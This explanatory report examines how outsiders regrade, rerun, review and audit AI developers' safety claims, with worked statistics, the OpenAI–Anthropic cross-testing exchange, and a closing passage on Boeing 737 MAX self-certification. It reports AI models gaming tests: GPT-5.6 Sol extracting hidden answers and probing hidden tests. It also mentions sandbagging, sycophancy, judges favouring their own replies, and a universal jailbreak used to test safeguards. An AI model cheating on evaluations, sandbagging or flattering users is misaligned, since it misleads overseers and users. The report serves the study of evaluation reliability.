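# Independent Regrading and Third-Party Audits of AI Safety Claims

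## Safety claims and the ways outsiders can check them

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The same companies usually also grade those tests, decide what the grades mean and publish the conclusion. Independent regrading, outside testing and auditing let outsiders check that work. A *safety claim* is a developer's statement about a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards (the filters and trained refusals meant to stop misuse), or about the resulting risk. An *assessor* is any outside person or body that checks such a claim, such as a government institute, non-profit research group or private firm.

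*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving third-party auditors privileged, secured access to a developer's private information, to address concerns about whether developers have enough incentive to report accurately on themselves. It also acknowledged that the field had no established techniques for auditing AI systems. A few years later, the British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

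*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a company's own testing tends to fall short. The company's staff cannot foresee every risk of a new system, and they work for a firm that judges whether its own product is too risky to sell while competing on capability, speed and market position. The first problem would remain even if the company had no commercial motive.

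### One claim, from test to publication

Suppose a developer announces that "our model gives harmful help in 2% of 1,000 test prompts". To reach a figure like this, staff typically choose the prompts and the test conditions, and the model produces one output for each prompt. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, scores each output and marks 20 of them as harmful. Someone compares the 2% with the company's own threshold, say 3%, and the company publishes the conclusion that the model does not give meaningful help to people who intend harm. Errors can enter at any of these steps, even if everyone involved is honest.

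The prompts may measure the wrong thing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may test general microbiology rather than the ability to create a weapon. If the danger comes from novices, prompts written in an expert's style are a poor guide, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. The prompts may also be contaminated, meaning that they or close variants of them appeared in the model's training data. A model that learned to refuse these particular prompts could look safer than it would on new ones.

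A model's outputs in a test depend partly on the *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A weak harness can hide an ability altogether. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million. Refusals can mislead testers too, because a model that declines a clumsily worded request may comply with a better one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

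The grader then needs a rule for deciding, for example, whether a recipe with one step missing counts as harmful help, and two careful people could write different rules. UK AISI uses AI models as graders, gives them rubrics written by domain experts, and calibrates them against human scores, but it still warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. A case in OpenAI's playbook shows how much grading can change a result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

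Choosing an exact threshold, such as 3%, still requires judgment. A 2% chance of getting help on each attempt only delays a user who can retry as often as he likes. If the company sets the threshold after seeing the result, or words it loosely, staff facing a release date can interpret the result favorably. UK AISI says it aims to define in advance which results would count as above the threshold.

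A published claim can go further than the test supports. The figure comes from one set of prompts, one version of the model and one grader, but a reader who sees only "does not give meaningful help" learns none of this. The Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers to look for reasoning flaws that include selective use of supportive data and the treatment of absent evidence as evidence of absence. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion that was accurate at the time can mislead within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

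### Six arrangements for checking it

Under *self-certification*, the developer runs the test, grades it and decides whether its own threshold has been crossed, all without outside involvement. Each of the other five arrangements opens some of these steps to an assessor.

| Check | What the assessor does with the 2% claim | What the assessor can test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade | Scores the same 1,000 outputs again | The grades | Prompts, test conditions, threshold, conclusion |
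| Rerun | Repeats the same test and obtains new outputs | The outputs, and mistakes in carrying out the test | Choice of prompts, threshold, conclusion |
| Independent evaluation | Tests the model with a test of its own | Whether the conclusion survives a different test | The developer's count of 20, the threshold decision |
| Review | Examines whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion | Test design, threshold decision, conclusion | Mistakes in the outputs and grades that the documents do not show |
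| Audit | Checks the claim and the company's practices against a stated standard, using non-public information | Potentially every step | Matters outside the standard, or hidden from the auditor |

A regrade requires the least from the developer, who shares the outputs and grading rules but doesn't have to give access to the model. If the second grader finds 50 harmful outputs out of 1,000, the figure becomes 5%, which puts the model over the threshold, and the two sides can argue about specific texts. A regrade can't fix a bad set of outputs. If the model refused because the prompts were clumsily worded, the second grader sees the same refusals as the first.

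To rerun a test, the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, and the Forum admits that these are often difficult to obtain. Assessors therefore tend to rerun only tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can reveal coding mistakes, sensitivity to small changes of wording and the effect of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Some difference between two runs is due to chance. If the assessor reuses the developer's prompts and rubric, agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because any fault in the prompts or rubric is present in both.

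An independent evaluation that uses its own prompts may not show whether the developer's reported figure was correct. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful help in 2% of cases, and an assessor using different prompts finds 9%. The developer can reply that 2% was correct for the original prompts, and both figures may be right. The assessor's result is stronger evidence about the broad conclusion that the model gives no meaningful help than about the 2% figure. If several assessors reach that conclusion by different methods, confidence in it should rise.

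Reviews are useful where outsiders could not repeat the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, the company estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure these experiments needed, so OpenAI asked assessors to examine its methods and results instead. It changed its procedure after their comments and recorded which recommendations it had adopted. A reviewer of the 2% claim could similarly object that the prompts leave out novices, but would probably not discover that a software fault had scored 30 harmful outputs as harmless.

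Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor can assess these against the developer's own safety policy, a regulation or industry best practice. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether the company ran a test several times and reported only the best result, which other assessors usually cannot do. How far to trust the auditor's findings depends on how much the auditor saw and how much it took on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to express this.

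Writers on the subject use the same terms differently. Miranda Bogen, a speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, complains that people use "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities. OpenAI reserves "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for a broader judgement about whether evidence supports a claim. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the analysis of organisations as well as models. A statement that a model "underwent external evaluation" could therefore refer to almost any row of the table.

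### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate facts from those who analyse evidence, a difference that the usual names for these activities obscure. In the invented case, a regrade, a rerun and an independent evaluation all yield new facts about the model or its outputs, while a reviewer takes the existing facts and asks what follows from them. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs probably call for different skills, and he doubts that one organisation should do both; the people who try to break into a company's network, for instance, gain little from sharing an office with those who write the overall assessment. He finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate the two jobs.

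He also expects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will produce only a small share of the important facts and companies will report the rest. If he is right, the analysts' conclusions will depend largely on the companies' figures. If those figures are wrong, the conclusions will be wrong too, even if the analysts reason correctly. This is a reason to have somebody regrade or rerun at least the results that determine the decision, whether or not the analysts' own organisation does it.

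The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work into three categories by its purpose for the developer, and these do not match the categories in the previous scheme. *Confirmation* checks the developer's existing assessment. It includes replication, which produces facts, as well as reviews of methodology and of the whole argument, which analyse evidence. *Robustness* work tests the claim by different methods, either with an assessor's own evaluation or through adversarial testing, in which experts try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. In *supplementation*, outsiders lend expertise or capacity to the developer's internal team, for example by designing a biology test that the company could not write itself. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. If a biologist writes the 1,000 prompts and the company does everything else, the test is probably better, but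 the company is still certifying its own result.

Shlegeris also discusses assessors who study confidential material and publish only a verdict. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he says he doesn't mean the term as a criticism. His test is whether the conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. If an assessor writes that it regraded all 1,000 outputs and found 50 harmful, the report passes because it states the fact, even though readers cannot verify it. If the assessor writes only that it examined private evidence and the risk looks acceptable, the report fails because readers have nothing to reason from.

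The withheld material may belong to the assessor rather than the company. Shlegeris gives the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI as examples. UK AISI says it wants to share enough for others to trust its results without revealing its full testing methodology.

Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that other industries rely on auditors who read sensitive records and publish conclusions outsiders can use. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a full account of how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it. But readers must then trust the assessor instead of the developer, so the assessor's choices matter a great deal. METR is unusually open about such choices in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It discloses that it contested redactions only selectively, and that in some cases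 it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and may well be right to, but readers cannot tell whether the omitted material would have changed the assessment.

### When a check holds the developer to account

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applied to a safety claim, this requires a claim on record, someone able to contradict it, an audience that hears the contradiction, and a consequence for whoever made the claim.

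A safety claim must be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. An assessor can check a claimed rate of 2% on a given set of prompts, for a given version and rubric, against a threshold of 3%, but no test result could contradict "we take safety seriously". Internal logs alone are not enough. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which builds on Bovens, treats record-keeping as supporting accountability when the records help someone give an account to a forum.

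An outside assessor needs skill, access and permission to publish in order to publicly contradict a developer's safety claim. An assessor who has the skill and access to find a contradictory result, but whose contract gives the developer the final say on publication, can't publish it without the developer's approval.

There is less agreement about who should hear it. Bovens's forum can be quite small. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. On that view, a board that learns of the 5% and keeps it private has met only part of the obligation.

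*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) stresses that the actor's obligation must be enforceable and that sanctions may follow. A Center for Democracy and Technology report on AI auditing (CDT, 2025) adds milder consequences: an assessment against a defined standard can motivate voluntary fixes, trigger required ones or decide whether a product may enter the market. In the invented case, the corrected 5% might delay the release or oblige the company to strengthen its safeguards and test again. If the company may ignore the figure, the assessment is only advice, though advice can still help. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them.

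## Test scores that change with the grader or the tester

A developer that reports 2% harmful outputs could often have reported a different figure for the same model, because the figure depends on the scoring rule, who or what applies it, the harness, and who runs the test. In 2025 and 2026, several testers published results under more than one set of conditions, which gives a rough idea of how much a score can vary.

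### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. METR reports results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that it predicts the model will complete half the time. The figure matters for safety because a model that can finish long projects alone might, for instance, automate AI research.

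GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids to score better. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests checked. No public model that METR had run on the same harness had a higher detected cheating rate. METR then calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

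| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The standard rule, which counts these attempts as failures, is defensible because the model never did the assigned work. But it may give too low a figure, since a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming it couldn't, but leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the interval then extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes measures how well the model obtains a passing score by any means, which might interest someone worried about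 hacking but isn't what the tasks are meant to measure.

The model's behaviour is identical in every row, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. For GPT-5.4, an earlier model, the same question changed the estimate by a factor of about two, from about 13 hours to 6. METR regards none of the three new figures as a robust measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says that it changed no conclusion as a result.

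How a grader scores cheating affects some developers' results much more than others'. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Counting exploits as successes on tests like these could greatly inflate Gemini's score but would barely change Astra's.

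### Four AI judges and the same 200 answers

Someone still has to apply a grading rule after it is fixed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's final message and gave the rest to four AI models. A reply counted as safe if it acknowledged that something was missing, qualified its advice or asked a question, and as unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway.

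GPT-5.5 first graded all 200 replies alone. Afrasyab later had four models from different companies regrade the same texts. The judges were also the models under test, so each graded its own replies along with the other models'. The table gives the share of replies that each judge rated appropriate.

| Replies written by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
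|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5's result varies by about 20 points depending on the judge. Its rate of unsafe replies was 14% by its own grading and 30% by the other three judges' grading. It ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge but third on the full panel's scores, and it stayed third whichever single judge Afrasyab removed. The change in rank means less than the change in rate, because GPT-5.5 led Grok by only one reply out of 50 under its own grading.

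Part of that gap is general leniency. GPT-5.5 rated replies from other companies' models about 5 points higher than the other judges did, and its own replies 16 points higher. That leaves about 11 points that general leniency doesn't explain. For GPT-5.5 alone, 50 conversations are too few to rule out chance. Across all four judges, Afrasyab found a tendency to favour the model from their own company that was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), though he added this analysis after seeing the first results. Because the study included only one model per company, it can't show whether the judges favoured a model family or a familiar writing style.

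The judges agreed with one another on 88% of replies on average, which sounds high. Raw agreement is a poor guide, however, because two graders who both say "safe" most of the time will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the share of items on which two graders agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two graders agree on 88% of 1,000 outputs and each calls 90% of the outputs safe. By chance alone, they would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both say "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance (e) is 82%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each grader flags 100 outputs as harmful, but only 40 outputs are on both lists.

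In the medical study, the same 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.65 (Fleiss' version, for more than two graders). The judges called only about 78% of replies appropriate, so they would agree by chance on about 66% of items, which makes their 88% agreement more impressive.

Percent agreement is most misleading for rare harms. If two graders each flag 20 of 1,000 outputs but never flag the same one, they still agree on 96% of the items. Kappa can be low merely because one label dominates, so Afrasyab also reports Gwet's AC1. The most useful thing an assessor can publish is the number of outputs flagged by both graders, by only one, and by neither.

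### One model in two harnesses

A grader can only score what the model produced, and that depends on the harness. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in hacking tests on simulated networks when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves relevant context as a task gets longer. An assessor using a harness without compaction would have underestimated how dangerous the model could be.

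The playbook also cites CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, where switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the scores and the costs. OpenAI adds that a harness which tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness.

The playbook recommends matching the harness to the claim. For claims about the most a model can do, the tester should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably assemble. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI wants reports to call the result a lower bound. For comparisons between models, the tester should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR did something similar when it changed its tasks and infrastructure and re-evaluated models under the new setup instead of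 mixing old and new scores.

To support a claim that safeguards hold, a test should use a harness that a serious attacker would build. UK AISI did this for GPT-5.5. Its testers found a *universal jailbreak*, a single pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests, then wrote a harness that automatically inserted the pattern into each exchange. A test that tried requests one at a time would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

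OpenAI has an interest in these recommendations, because a stronger harness usually makes its models look more capable. It also asks assessors to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding tool, which is sensible because many people will use them there. Its suggestion of Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies is more doubtful, because a harness that suits one company's models may handicap another's.

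### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. Both used the ordinary programming interface (API), and each relaxed some external safety filters so the other's tests could run. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

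*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent based on Claude played users and invented unusual situations, and a Claude judge scored the transcripts, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. Each model's scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. On most measures, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, including advice on terrorist attacks, and a direct request was often enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or endorsing their mistaken beliefs.

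For its half, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. OpenAI and the non-profit Apollo Research also designed 13 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

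The Claude models also did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways, and scored the replies with its own automatic grader. Staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. One prompt asked how a landlord could turn away disabled or elderly tenants without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and included a reminder to apply them equally to everyone. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, whose refusals tend to be less blunt.

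Anthropic's tests had a similar fault. Bowman and colleagues used a text-only harness they had built and tuned for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but the harness discarded the OpenAI models' private reasoning between turns, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to shortcomings of this kind. Several of OpenAI's tests were biased against its own models, because it had developed them by looking for those models' weaknesses. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

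Each company was also grading a direct competitor. A harsh report might win customers, but it would invite a harsh report in return, and a mild exchange could suit both. The companies shared their results with each other before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings, which also gave each a chance to object. Relations were uneasy, and Anthropic had earlier restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over terms-of-service violations, according to SQ Magazine. The findings that ran against the tester's interest deserve the most trust, such as Anthropic's praise of o3 and OpenAI's correction of its own grader in Claude's favour. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 makes Anthropic look better by comparison, though readers can judge the published excerpts of harmful replies for themselves.

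The exercise covered only models already on sale, so it could not have delayed a release. But OpenAI learned how its models behaved in situations that its own tests had not emphasised, such as opportunities to report wrongdoing to the press. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's work taught them about limitations in Claude.

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic seems to remain the only one of its kind. Bowman and colleagues expected such efforts to stay a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of coordination, and suggested that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* disclosed talks about a second round. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the proposal as a legally binding agreement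 under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise to keep none of the data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage, but other outlets have not clearly confirmed this.

### How much difference chance can make

Some disagreement between two tests is due to chance. For 20 harmful outputs in 1,000, the usual 95% interval for the long-run rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. The developer's 2% result in the invented example therefore doesn't rule out a long-run rate at the 3% threshold.

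Now suppose an assessor reruns the test with another 1,000 prompts of the same kind and finds 3%. Together the two runs contain 50 harmful outputs in 2,000, or 2.5%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much two such runs typically differ by luck, is

√(0.025 × 0.975 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0070,

or 0.7 percentage points. The observed gap of 1 point is about 1.4 standard errors (z ≈ 1.4). Two runs of the same test on the same model would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, so the rerun does not refute the developer. It doesn't vindicate the developer either, because the same data also fit a true gap of more than 2 points.

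With 10,000 prompts in each run, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points. The same 1-point gap then gives a z of about 4.5, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. An assessor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 2% and 3% needs about 3,800 prompts in each run.

These figures assume that every output is an independent draw. If the assessor reuses the developer's exact prompts, differences between prompts no longer add to the noise, so a smaller gap can be meaningful. In the extreme case, where 20 prompts always produce harm and 980 never do, two faithful runs would match exactly. Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. Ten thousand outputs from 50 prompts, each repeated 200 times, give a very precise measure of the model's behaviour on those 50 prompts but little information about its behaviour on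 others.

### What a regrade and a rerun can separate

Chance is one of five reasons why a published figure may mislead. Regrades and reruns detect different ones.

| Possible fault | Regrade | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outputs | Cannot detect it | Detects it, if large enough |
| Biased grader | Detects it, if the new grader uses the same rule | Misses it, if the old grader scores the new outputs |
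| Choice of rule | Detects its effect, if one grader applies both rules | Misses it |
| Weak elicitation (a harness or prompts that hide an ability) | Misses it | Misses it |
| Selective reporting | Misses it, unless the assessor gets the outputs of every run | Can suggest it, especially over many claims |

If a developer finds 20 harmful outputs among 1,000 and a regrade of the same outputs finds 50, chance variation in the model's outputs can't explain the difference. The two graders must disagree about at least 30 of the outputs. The direction of the disagreements shows whether they come from carelessness or bias. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 and the stricter of two independent clinicians disagreed on 18 of 50 replies, and GPT-5.5 was more lenient in 17 of those. If both graders had made random slips, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 7,000 tries, treating the replies as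 independent.

The count doesn't show which grader was right. An assessor who changes both the grader and the rule also can't tell which change caused a gap in scores. The assessor can separate the two effects by first giving both graders the same written rule and then having one grader apply both rules.

Selective reporting is harder to catch. Suppose a model's true rate is 3%, right at the company's threshold, and the company runs the 1,000-prompt test 20 times. Single runs will vary around 3% with a standard deviation of about 0.54 points, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 1.9 standard deviations below 3% on average. The company can therefore expect at least one run near 2%, which it could publish without altering any grades. A regrade of that run would confirm the score. One rerun would probably score near 3%, but with 1,000 prompts per run, a one-point difference could be due to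 chance and wouldn't prove selective reporting.

Many reruns can provide stronger evidence than one, because reruns of honestly reported figures should come out higher about as often as lower. If an assessor reran ten separate claims and each showed a gap in the same direction with a z of 1.4, the combined z would be 1.4 × √10, or about 4.4, which is about as strong as the single test with 10,000 prompts. The prospect of such a check may also discourage misreporting, as it did among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Reading the company's internal records is more direct, but it requires an auditor or a reviewer with unusual access, such as METR has had at Anthropic.

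Neither check detects weak elicitation, because both keep the developer's prompts and harness. Detecting it requires an independent evaluation or a rerun that deliberately changes the harness.

### When the second opinion is wrong too

A second grader adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of harmful outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 4%. If they miss the same outputs, the figure is still 20%, and their agreement makes people more confident in a wrong result. AI judges trained on similar text may well be closer to the second case.

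The medical study supports the objection. Afrasyab and two independent clinicians each labelled 50 of the replies, and the two clinicians did so without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. All four AI judges had called 31 of the 50 appropriate, but the stricter clinician agreed on only 74% of those and the more lenient one on 84%. The clinicians agreed with each other on just 74% of all 50 replies, so neither is a perfect standard. Some of the test material was also poor. Of the 33 distinct prompts behind these replies, 24 broke off mid-word, and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks for which caution wasn't the right standard. When Afrasyab kept only the clinical cases where he judged that important information really was missing, the gap between the AI judges and the clinicians' consensus grew.

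This is a good argument against only adding more AI judges of the same sort, but a weaker one against regrading. Two similar graders who agree may share a mistake, but when they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and anybody can then read the text to check. The sensible response is to choose a second grader who is likely to make different mistakes, and to have human experts read a random sample of the outputs that every AI judge passed, since nobody would otherwise recheck them. Afrasyab's sample of 50 was large enough to expose a 32-point difference between GPT-5.5 and the stricter clinician, but detecting a 3-point difference would require a far larger sample.

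The other form of the objection is that outsiders use the model badly, as when Anthropic had trouble with tool use in the 2025 exchange. A developer can fairly complain about a bad score from a harness that its model was never meant to use. But if an outsider gets a model to do something dangerous with a clumsy harness, the finding is still valid, because a better harness would hardly remove the ability. The developer should not cite the result as reassurance if such a test finds no danger.

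Developers can help assessors by sharing what they know about their models. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness for the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. Such help makes the assessor more competent but also more dependent on the developer, and a company that has elicited its own model poorly will pass on poor advice. The assessor could run the test once with the developer's setup and once with its own, then publish both scores. This takes more work but lets readers see whether the setup changes the result.

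### How rare outside results are

Most published scores have no second score to compare them with. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. That party is sometimes the developer and sometimes an outsider, so the figure measures how rarely anyone checks a score, not how many scores come from developers.

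When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that half of all single scores are wrong, because people may be more likely to repeat popular or disputed tests, and differences in setup explain some of the gaps. Readers often can't tell whether setup explains a particular gap, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. When both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and the developers filled in none. Most of these results measure general ability rather than danger, but safety testing looks no more open. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, writes that much of it still happens inside the companies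 that build the models.

Developers' claims about open-weight models should be the easiest to check, because anyone can download the models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on such models. Two AI models from different companies coded each report independently, a third settled their disagreements, and a program verified that every passage they quoted existed. The two coders' kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.88 depending on the question, so the counts here include some grading error. Only 8 of the 40 reports reran the competing models under one setup before claiming to beat them. Four stated that they used more than one training run, and readers of the other 36 can't tell how much of the reported result would hold up if the model were trained again.

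## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

Since outsiders rarely check AI test results, it matters how far people can trust a company that certifies its own product. Aviation has decades of experience with this. American aircraft makers do most of the safety certification of their own planes on the government's behalf, and American airlines have an excellent safety record. But the Boeing 737 MAX was also certified this way, and two of them crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

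### The case for letting the maker certify

A manufacturer usually knows its product better than anyone. Its engineers remember the early designs, failed tests and compromises, which an outsider may need months to learn. Outside experts are also scarce, and waiting for them delays useful products, including some that are safer than the ones they replace. A company that certifies its own product doesn't have to show outsiders its trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. It also has good reason to be careful, because a disaster brings lawsuits, lost customers and sometimes prosecution.

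Defenders of self-certification can add that outside checks often fall short. Auditors may go easy on clients who pay them, as some did in Gujarat's factories and in corporate finance, and regulators can grow too close to the industry they supervise. In practice, the choice is often between a manufacturer with a conflict of interest and an outsider who knows much less about the product.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

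The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before the plane can carry passengers. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to qualified people in industry, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) report *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review from a team that included experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities.

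Under a programme introduced in 2005, the FAA could delegate to a whole company, which then ran its own certification unit. Until then the FAA had appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with an FAA official. Boeing appointed about 1,500 of its employees as "authorised representatives", with little FAA involvement. They acted for the FAA on delegated tasks, but Boeing paid and supervised them. They had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing's unit first.

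The FAA intended to delegate routine, well-understood work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it delegated more and more to Boeing, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. These figures come from the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose June 2020 report is a source for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

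The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. In 2015 the inspector general had already warned that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many people this supervision needed. He also found that FAA inspections often turned up paperwork errors instead of problems that could bring down a plane.

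### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air plane and four times on the Ethiopian one. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues it identified.

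Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Boeing managers extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. The House committee found that Boeing did not then redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The JATR found that Boeing also failed to update the preliminary safety assessment it had prepared for the FAA.

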